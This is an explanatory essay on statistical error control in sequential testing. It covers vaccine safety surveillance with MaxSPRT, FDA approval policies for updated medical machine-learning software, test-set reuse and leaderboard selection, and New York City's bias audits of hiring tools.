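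The calculation also assumes that data stay the same once the analyst has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) calls this the "anchoring assumption." It can fail with health records, because clinics add and correct diagnoses after a look at the data.

### Wald's two boundaries

The Datalink's own method grew out of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945, which compares two exact claims as data arrive. For a vaccine, the claims could be that it has no effect on some condition and that it multiplies the risk by a chosen number, r. If past rates predict μ cases among the people vaccinated so far, and the analyst has observed c, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

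c ln r − (r − 1)μ.

This total rises with each new case and falls as more people receive the vaccine without further cases. The analyst continues until the total reaches one of two boundaries, and concludes that the vaccine raises the risk if it reaches the upper one, or that it does not if it reaches the lower one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of size r, Wald's boundaries for the likelihood ratio are approximately 0.80/0.05, or 16, and 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. On the logarithmic scale they are 2.77 and −1.56.

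Any set of results that reaches the upper boundary is at least 16 times as probable with the harmful vaccine as with a harmless one. If the harmful vaccine reaches the boundary 80% of the time, a harmless one can therefore reach it at most 5% of the time, however often the analyst checks the results. Tests by betting are based on the same reasoning.

Choosing r is difficult. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the Datalink team once got opposite answers about a childhood vaccine, depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase in risk or for a doubling. Suppose a vaccine truly raises the risk by 20%, and analysts observe 240 cases when they expected 200. With r = 1.2, the formula gives 3.8, which is above the upper boundary. With r = 2, it gives −33.6, and the test would have cleared the vaccine long before, because 240 cases is much closer to the 200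 expected with no added risk than to the 400 expected if the risk doubled.

### Letting the data choose the risk

Kulldorff and colleagues removed this choice with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which the Datalink team was already using when the full description appeared in 2011. The analyst replaces r with the value that fits the data best, c/μ, and the log likelihood ratio becomes

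LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ),

or zero if there are no more cases than expected. The analyst raises a signal if the LLR reaches a critical value, and otherwise stops when the number of expected cases reaches a limit, T, chosen in advance. There is no lower boundary. Picking the best-fitting r after seeing the data gives chance more room, so Wald's simple formula for the upper boundary no longer applies and the critical value has to come from a numerical calculation. For an overall error of 5%, Kulldorff and Silva give 2.85 when T is 1, 3.63 when T is 20 and 4.32 when T is 1,000.

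Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, applied the test to Menactra, a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. One of the outcomes was thrombocytopenia, a shortage of blood platelets. The first case came in week 12, when the expected number based on past rates was about 0.08. The LLR was therefore 0.08 − 1 + ln(1/0.08), or about 1.6, which was below the critical value of 2.86. Two cases by that week would have raised the LLR to about 4.5 and produced a signal. By week 106 there had been a second case, but the expected number had grown to 0.73, so the LLR was about 0.75. A signal would then have required four cases.

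A single case can produce a signal if it comes very early. When T is 1, one case is enough if the number expected from past rates is still below about 0.02. Some monitors therefore required at least two or three cases but kept the same critical value, which made the chance of a false signal lower than the limit they had set. Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the critical values to allow for such a rule. When T is 20 and the vaccine doubles the risk, requiring at least three cases lowers the critical value to 3.29 and raises the power from 92.1% to 93.6%. Signals also come slightly sooner on average, after 6.6 expected cases instead of 7.0.

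### Ten signals, one confirmed

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviews three years of the weekly checks, in a network that then covered 9.2 million people a year. The team monitored five vaccines for five to seven preselected outcomes each, or 25 to 35 vaccine-outcome pairs in total. Ten signals appeared. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the team investigated the other nine and found them spurious.

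MaxSPRT limits the chance of a false signal over all the looks at one pair, but it does not limit the family-wise error rate across pairs, which would be 79% for 30 independent pairs with no real side effects. The average number of false signals would be only 1.5, though, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the nine. Yih and colleagues also blame imprecise background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, mistakes in the medical records, and changes over time in how often a condition occurred or how doctors coded it.

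When the expected rate is too low, collecting more data makes false signals more likely. If the true background rate of a condition is one and a half times the historical rate used in the calculation, a harmless vaccine looks the same as one that raises the risk by half. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, it would produce a signal 45% of the time if T is 20 and 98% of the time if T is 100, even after correcting for repeated looks.

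Davis describes a case from the first test runs on old data, in which the newer, acellular vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough appeared to cause more seizures than the older whole-cell version. Earlier trials had suggested otherwise. Health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years, and the result reversed once the team controlled for that trend.

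*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) proposes measuring such bias with negative controls, which are pairs of a vaccine and an outcome it cannot plausibly cause. If these pairs regularly produce high relative risks, the analyst raises the critical value accordingly.

### The combined measles vaccine

The confirmed signal concerned MMRV, a vaccine licensed in 2005 that protects against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) in one injection. Doctors already knew that measles vaccines occasionally cause febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever), but not whether the combined vaccine caused more of them than separate injections.

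*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein and colleagues, 2010) describes weekly checks of six outcomes among children aged 12 to 23 months, which the team began in 2007. After about 43,000 doses, the risk of a febrile seizure 7 to 10 days after the combined vaccine appeared roughly double that after separate injections on the same day. The team told the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in February 2008, and the committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine.

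The team kept counting until October 2008, when 83,107 children had received MMRV, and compared them with 376,354 who had received separate injections. The relative risk of febrile seizure in days 7 to 10 was 1.98 (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), which amounted to one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. An ordinary trial is too small to reveal this difference, since giving MMRV to 5,000 children would lead to only about two extra seizures.

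Klein and colleagues also tested the result in ways the weekly system could not. Reviewers who did not know which vaccine each child had received read 451 medical charts and confirmed febrile seizures in 87% of them. Another analysis included only children who had seizures and compared seizures in days 7 to 10 with those much later. It still gave a ratio of 1.92, which lasting differences between the two groups of children could not explain because the analysis compared each child's risk at different times.

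The confirmation was only partly independent, because the 83,107 children included those whose data had produced the original signal. Signals tend to appear when chance has raised the count, so pooling old and new data can somewhat overstate the risk. But another research group had also found more febrile seizures after MMRV, so the effect is unlikely to be due only to chance in the first 43,000 doses. The CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children unless the parents preferred the combined one.

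### Very rare outcomes

The weekly test works well when past rates predict a reasonable number of cases. The table gives Kulldorff and Silva's figures for the test's power when no minimum number of cases is required.

| Expected cases by the end of monitoring | Vaccine doubles the risk | Vaccine quadruples the risk | Vaccine raises the risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 57% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 99% | over 99.9% |
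| 10 | 69% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Continuous testing with MaxSPRT loses fairly little power. If the vaccine doubles the risk, a single test after 20 expected cases would detect the increase 97% of the time, compared with 92% for MaxSPRT. But MaxSPRT signals after 7 expected cases on average, so far fewer people receive the vaccine before anyone notices the problem.

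Rarity increases the number of doses needed much more. At the seizure rate that Klein and colleagues found after separate injections, 43,000 doses are enough to expect 20 seizures in days 7 to 10. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis, is almost 300 times rarer over the six weeks after vaccination that the Datalink monitors. Lieu and colleagues put its background rate at 1.4 cases per 100,000 people a year, or about one case per 620,000 doses over those six weeks. It would take over 12 million doses to expect 20 cases, more than the number of people in the network.

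By the summer of 2005, doctors and patients had sent four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Menactra vaccine to a national voluntary reporting system. The Datalink had found no cases after two years and about 120,000 doses. Davis writes that the lack of a signal reassured federal agencies and helped vaccination continue, but acknowledges that a more definitive answer would require a much larger study.

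This gave limited reassurance, because past rates predicted only 0.19 cases in that many doses. Even a harmless vaccine would have produced no cases 82% of the time. By the rule of three, zero cases would not have been surprising even if the vaccine had raised the risk about 15-fold. The count was more informative about the absolute risk, since it ruled out a rate much above 1 in 40,000 doses. The team planned to continue until 230,000 people had received the vaccine, which would have raised the expected number of cases only to 0.37.

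The system can detect a rare outcome quickly if the increase in risk is very large. Lieu and colleagues replayed the history of Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that its maker withdrew in 1999 because it could cause intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction. Formal studies had found that the risk was more than 20 times higher in about the first two weeks after vaccination. In the replay, the weekly test produced a signal after 16 weeks, in May 1999. People were also noticing the problem through voluntary reports at about that time, so the test would probably not have saved much time. But it would have given officials a rate to compare with the background rate, which voluntary reports cannot provide.

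Incomplete records cause further delay. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone et al., 2025), a review of 18 such studies, notes that Datalink analysts have sometimes waited 12 weeks for more complete records. Without the wait, missing cases could make a vaccine look safer than it is.

### From a signal to a verdict

Experts on drug safety define a signal as evidence of a possible causal link strong enough "to justify verificatory action," a phrase Leite quotes. The first checks are often routine. Petousis-Harris, in *Vaccine safety signals*, suggests confirming that the background rates match published ones, rechecking the computer code, reading medical records to remove wrongly coded cases, and seeing whether cases cluster at a plausible time after vaccination. If the signal remains after these checks, researchers design a study with a better comparison group.

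Separating the two stages makes a positive finding far more trustworthy. Suppose 1 of 30 pairs is a real side effect, and the weekly test has 92% power and a 5% error rate. On average it will produce 1.45 false signals and 0.92 real ones, so only about two signals in five are real. A second test on new data, with the same power and error rate, would cut the false signals to 0.07, and over nine in ten confirmed signals would be real. But the chance of missing the side effect would rise from 8% to 15%. Testers who screen AI models quickly and confirm the results more carefully face the same trade-off. The calculation assumes that the two tests do not share a source of bias. If both use the same faulty background rate, the second will tend to be wrong in the same way as the first.

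Officials can act before the second stage. The advisory committee dropped its preference for MMRV on preliminary evidence, but that step was easy to reverse, and children could still get the same protection from separate injections. Withdrawing the only vaccine against a dangerous disease on equally early evidence would be much harder to justify.

The weekly checks are also only one source of signals. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) recounts that individual case reports from Israel and the United States first pointed to heart inflammation in young men after mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers then examined the reports using rapid cycle analyses they had planned in advance.

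Of the 18 studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 12 only looked for signals and did not report a more rigorous follow-up. In contrast, *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* (2025) describes a study of Abrysvo, a vaccine against a common respiratory virus, whose plan starts with rapid cycle analysis and continues with a full cohort study.

Follow-up matters even when a signal fades. The first people to get a vaccine may have an unusual risk of illness, as the Vaccine Safety Datalink (2023) warns in a presentation on its COVID-19 work, so an early excess of cases can shrink as others get the vaccine. During the rollout of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, the weekly checks signaled a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, but Gandhi and colleagues report that it did not last. A separate study of older Americans on Medicare later found a smaller increase, of roughly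 three extra cases per million doses, and in 2021 the Food and Drug Administration required a warning on the label.

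## Medical software approved update by update

Unlike a vaccine, medical software can change between one audit and the next. Once its maker retrains it on new patients or adds a new input, trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The FDA long avoided this problem by approving only "locked" medical algorithms, which manufacturers could not change without another review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers make some changes under a plan agreed in advance, but left open how to decide which updates were good enough. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares six ways of deciding.

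One of their examples is ContaCT, which checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist. It detected 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one (its specificity). Training it on more scans could make it better or worse. Manufacturers can also have commercial reasons for changes that don't help patients. Feng and colleagues mention companies that changed products to extend a patent or make comparisons harder for competitors.

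### Margins and bio-creep

A regulator that required every update to be demonstrably better would block many harmless ones that make the software cheaper or easier to use. A non-inferiority test is less strict. An update passes if the data show, at the chosen confidence level, that it is not worse than a comparator by more than a stated margin. The null hypothesis is that the update is worse by more than the margin, so a 5% significance level limits the chance of passing such an update to 5%.

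Suppose a program fails in 1% of cases, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and the comparator is always the previous version. The first update fails in 1.3% of cases and passes. The second fails in 1.6%, again only 0.3 points worse than its comparator, and also passes. After ten such updates, the failure rate is 4%. Each decision was correct under the rule, and larger samples would not have changed it. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. If the comparator had remained the original version, the second update would have been outside the margin.

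Narrow margins require large tests. The required size comes from the formula for comparing two systems, with the distance to the margin replacing the difference between them. For an 80% chance of passing, an update exactly as good as its comparator needs about 4,900 trials per version, and one that is 0.3 points worse needs about 35,000. Developers with small test sets therefore tend to need wide margins, which leave more room for bio-creep. The choice of comparator matters just as much when Anthropic draws inferences from earlier Claude models, or when a developer uses the European code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models.

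### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated updates to diagnostic software, counting an update as acceptable if it lowered neither sensitivity nor specificity by more than 5 points and improved at least one of them. Requiring some improvement does not prevent bio-creep, because one update can lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 of specificity, and the next can do the reverse, which leaves both measures 1.25 points lower.

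Under two of the six policies, the regulator does no testing and either keeps the original version forever or approves every update. Under two more, the regulator tests each update at the 5% level, against either the latest approved version or the original. Under the last two, the regulator compares each update with every version approved so far and limits the errors across the whole series.

Under these last two policies, an approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so a large cumulative decline counts as an error even if each step was small. The first of the two limits the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 in 15 periods, or an average of one bad approval in every five windows.

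Comparing an update with every earlier version doesn't require a correction for multiple tests here. The analyst works from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. An update that is unacceptable compared with an earlier version can be approved only if it wrongly passes the test against that version, and that test already limits the chance of a wrong pass.

A fixed limit on bad approvals can be too strict for a developer who is making rapid progress. The other policy therefore limits two ratios:

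bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that also tested as superior to the previous benchmark, and a bad benchmark is one that is not really superior. As with the false discovery rate, more genuine successes allow more errors. The ratios divide by the number of benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

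### Error control without an end date

Vaccine monitors can spread their permitted error over a planned amount of data, but software updates have no planned end. A regulator could divide a 20% error allowance over an endless series of tests by giving 10% to the first, 5% to the second, and half as much to each later test. The tenth test would get 0.02%, and soon hardly any update could pass, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death."

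Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, avoids it by treating the permitted error as a budget that the analyst can replenish. Each test uses part of the budget when it starts. Under the policy that limits the bad approval count, the analyst recovers that part when the test drops out of the window. With one proposal per period, each test can use a little over 1% indefinitely. Under the policy that limits the ratios, finding a new benchmark also adds to the budget. Two new benchmarks in a window raise the total from 20% to 60%.

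But the guarantee covers only the window. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 periods allows an average of about two over 150 periods. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their two policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. One possible solution they suggest is a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

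### What the simulations found

The table gives average sensitivity in percent. The first two columns of figures describe the version in use at the end, and the last two give the average over the whole period.

| Policy | Updates get steadily worse (end) | Updates improve, then alternately decline and improve (end) | Retraining on more data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
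| Keep the original | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Limit bad approval count | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| Limit bad approval and benchmark ratios | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

When updates got steadily worse, about nine of them still passed when each was compared with the latest version. Sensitivity fell by 7.3 points, so the software missed 73 more of every 1,000 patients with the condition. Specificity fell almost as much.

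Comparing each update with the original prevented this, but a fixed baseline can be too lenient as well as too strict. It worked poorly when the updates first improved and then declined, because an update could lose nearly all of the gain over the original and still pass. The expected number of bad approvals reached 6.3 in a single window, compared with 0.02 when updates were compared with the latest version.

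The two policies with error control produced no bad approvals in either simulation. Each simulation had only 50 runs, so by the rule of three the chance of at least one bad approval in a run could still be as high as about 6%. Feng and colleagues also prove mathematically that both policies stay within their error limits, which is stronger evidence than the simulations.

The last two columns show how much this control reduced performance. With retraining on more data, average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower than under the policy of comparing with the latest version, and the versions in use at the end were almost equally good. Approving everything gave an average sensitivity 8 points higher than comparing with the latest version. In this simulation, most of the delay came from testing updates at all, and relatively little from limiting errors across the series.

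The proofs assume that the patient population stays the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, the policy limiting the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the unmodified original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods of this kind control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

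### Reusing the test set

Feng and colleagues also assumed a steady supply of new patients with confirmed diagnoses, at least 200 per period in most of the simulations. Many developers have no such supply and are tempted to reuse one test set. After each test, they keep the changes that scored better, including some that only happened to suit the items in that set. These accidental gains build up, so each later pass is weaker evidence of how the software will perform on new patients. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this "adaptive overfitting" and advises developers to consult a test set as infrequently as possible.

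Overfitting can happen even if the developer never sees the test items. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested each at the 10% level on the same 100 observations, and learned only whether it had passed. At least one worse version passed in 75% of the simulations. The study measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. By the end, the AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

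The main remedies limit what the developer can learn from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which compares a model's score on its training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the test score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The Ladder method, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions in 2015, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so competitors can't exploit small chance differences.

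A pass-or-fail result reveals even less. After nine such results there are 2^9, or 512, possible histories, so a developer with a fixed strategy could propose at most 512 different versions as the tenth. Over 15 updates, the possible versions total at most 32,767. Dividing the permitted error equally among them keeps the family-wise error rate below its limit, but leaves an error allowance of only 0.0003% for each test.

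The 2022 study, four of whose six authors worked at the FDA, makes this correction less severe. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error is transferred to later tests, which is called alpha-recycling. The correction can also be smaller because successive versions resemble each other, so their false passes tend to coincide. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 observations, where most updates were real improvements, the simple correction approved two updates on average and recycling raised this to 4.5. The best method approved 5.5, but it required the developer to write down in advance how the model would have changed without any test results.

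Reusing a test set can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a developer wants to know the accuracy of 50 versions, each to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all 50 estimates together. The formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) give a total of 1.9 million items if each version gets a new test set. If the developer fixed all 50 versions beforehand, one set of 38,000 would be enough. If the developer sees only whether each version passes or fails, and later versions depend on those results, applying the same kind of bound to every possible sequence of results gives about 190,000, a tenth of the total for new sets. These are worst-case figures, and real developers may need far fewer items.

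### Releasing the best of many candidates

Developers can also overstate quality without adapting to any results, by testing many candidates at once and reporting the best score. Suppose 27 versions all fail in 1% of cases, and the developer tests each in 500 independent trials. A typical version fails five times. The best-scoring version fails 1.2 times on average, so its measured failure rate is about 0.24%, about a quarter of the true rate.

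*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Their scores are not public, so the size of Meta's advantage is unknown.

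To measure the effect, the team submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about plus or minus 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With the same uncertainty, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulations are harder to use because it reports a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

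Choosing the best candidate is sensible when the candidates really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that difference may be real. But it would be a mistake for the developer to report the score that decided the choice, because choosing by that score biases it. A new test of the chosen version would remove the bias. Singh and colleagues instead ask the Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

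### The US rule on planned changes

In the United States, a manufacturer can now include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to market a medical device that uses AI. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement or new intended uses, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. In 2024, 28 of 168 newly authorized AI devices had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

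The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the December 2024 version addresses most of the problems above. It recommends testing each new version of a device against both the original and the last modified version. Manufacturers should keep test data separate from development, and the FDA expects them to collect new data for updates. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and drop the change, unless an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

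Comparing each update with both the original and the previous version is better than using either comparison alone, but performance can still decline. Suppose a program originally fails in 4% of cases and a major update reduces this to 1%. Ten further updates, each 0.3 points worse than the last, would bring the failure rate back to 4%. Each would pass both comparisons, because it is within a 0.5-point margin of the previous version and no worse than the original. Comparing updates with the best version so far, or with all approved versions, would stop the decline.

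The rules may need to change for chatbots and other generative systems. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use these systems and how to monitor the devices after release.

### Do these safeguards slow useful updates?

Delaying updates can also harm patients. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* notes that approving only locked systems strongly limits how much machine learning could improve patients' health. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed change plans, reviews could slow improvements.

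Fibresolve, a program that looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans, shows why developers want to avoid collecting new test data. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update, made under such a plan, that added age, sex and lung capacity to the inputs. The team, whose affiliations include the program's maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients used to validate the old one. The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the old one detected 34. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, well inside the 10-point margin. The team argues that reusing a locked set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. In this group, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days.

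This single reuse was probably harmless, because the developers trained the new version on other patients and made one planned change. Bio-creep could not have begun either, since the latest version before this update was still the original. A tenth update tested on the same 300 patients would deserve much less trust. A 10-point margin is wide for software that detects only 41% of cases, but the plan separately requires sensitivity to be significantly above 30%. A fixed minimum like this limits bio-creep whichever version the update is compared with.

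The objection is much stronger against fresh data than against a fixed baseline. Drug researchers need new patients to compare a new drug with an old one, but a software developer can run every earlier version on the same scans at little cost. For small updates, a separate test set that returns only a pass or a fail seems a reasonable substitute for new patients, if the developer replaces it often enough to keep up with changes in the patient population. Urgent repairs need a faster route because patients remain exposed to a known fault while the developer gathers evidence for the new version.

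## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Employers in New York City who use software to choose among job applicants must commission a bias audit of it every year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to this requirement, the city was the first place in the world to make employers commission and publish such audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor divides one set of applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. Some of these groups contain only a handful of people, so the auditor makes multiple comparisons, some of them using small samples.

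### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

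*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) contains the implementing rules, which require the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each group, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. A full audit covers two categories of sex, seven of race or ethnicity, and their 14 combinations, so it has 23 impact ratios. The group with the highest rate in each of these three sets is the reference, which leaves 20 comparisons.

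In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. This is an odd rule for small samples, because reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, although that is enough to estimate a 20% selection rate to within about two percentage points. In the department's second example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor would have to include the ratio for a group of four, because it makes up 2.4% of the total. A summary of the rules on the legal website JD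 Supra advises caution about ratios from such small groups.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law requires no particular action in response to the results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer can therefore comply with the law even if the ratios it publishes are very poor.

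The rules also let auditors use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit," but the department has set no standard for what counts as one. The phrase is confusing because significance describes results, and even a large audit of a fair tool should usually find no significant difference. The department could instead have asked for enough applicants to detect a disparity of a stated size. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave auditors to interpret the evidence.

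### Four fifths of a small number

Most readers of these audits judge them by the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb."

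Suppose a large reference group has a selection rate of 20%, so the benchmark is 16%. A group of 25 applicants falls below the benchmark if the tool selects three or fewer. If the group's true rate is also 20%, this happens by chance 23% of the time. If the true rate is only 14%, the group still meets the benchmark 47% of the time. With ten independent groups of 25, each with a true rate of 20%, the chance that at least one falls below the benchmark is 93%.

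| Applicants per group | An equally treated group is flagged | At least one of ten such groups is flagged | A group with a true rate of 14% clears the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% | 93% | 47% |
| 100 | 13% | 75% | 32% |
| 400 | 2% | 16% | 14% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 1% | 4% |

Larger groups reduce both errors. The figures optimistically assume that the auditor knows the reference rate exactly, but the rules compare every group with the one that has the highest observed rate. If an audit covers only ten equally treated groups of 25, the highest rate is usually inflated by chance, and on average about seven of the ten groups fall below four fifths of it.

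The department's example with 168 applicants has the same problem. The tool scores candidates for "culture fit," and 10 of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity have impact ratios below 0.8. Asian women have the lowest, at 0.33. Yet a standard chi-squared test for any difference among the 14 groups gives a p-value of about 0.5, so a tool that treats every group alike could easily produce a table like this by chance.

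### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many employers may have decided the law doesn't cover their software, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem.

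Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. *Null Compliance* had examined 386 ratios in 13 earlier reports and found 96% of them above 0.8. These findings are compatible, because if each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 comparisons would contain at least one low ratio 56% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since real ratios overlap and the samples differ, but the 53% is still only weak evidence that half of the tools discriminate.

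Missing data could also hide disparities. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The department's larger example has 250 unknown applicants and only 24 known Native American men, so the impact ratio for Native American men could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.83, depending on who the 250 were and how many the tool selected. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the one-group assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unrealistic. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones demographically.

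Some audits provide little information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, in some cases scores from a random number generator. Others combined applicants from several employers, as the rules allow. Pooling makes the groups larger, but it can hide one employer's disparity. Suppose nine employers each select 20% of their applicants from a group, and a tenth employer with the same number of applicants from that group selects 8%. The pooled rate is 18.8%, and against a reference rate of 20%, the impact ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity.

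Combining five years of annual audit data could help, since it would turn a group of 25 into one of 125. If the tool stayed the same, the chance of flagging an equally treated group would fall from 23% to 11%, and the chance of clearing a group with a true rate of 14% would fall from 47% to about 30%. If each year were judged separately, an equally treated group would have a 74% chance of being flagged at least once in five years. But Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and without version numbers a reader often can't tell whether the tool has changed.

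Official reviews of these audits have missed problems too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective." City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

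Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. Closer checks would make employers publish more complete audits, but would not make a ratio based on four people more reliable.

### Three ways to correct for ten comparisons

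An auditor can replace the four-fifths benchmark with a significance test for each group. The null hypothesis is that the group's selection rate is no lower than the reference rate. Suppose ten groups each have 100 applicants and the reference rate is again 20%. The p-value is the probability that the tool would select that few people or fewer from a group it treats equally. The table shows the five groups with the lowest counts. The tool selected at least 17 people from each of the other five, so their p-values are well above 5%.

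| Selected out of 100 | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 0.23% | 0.5% | 0.56% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 0.63% | 1.5% |
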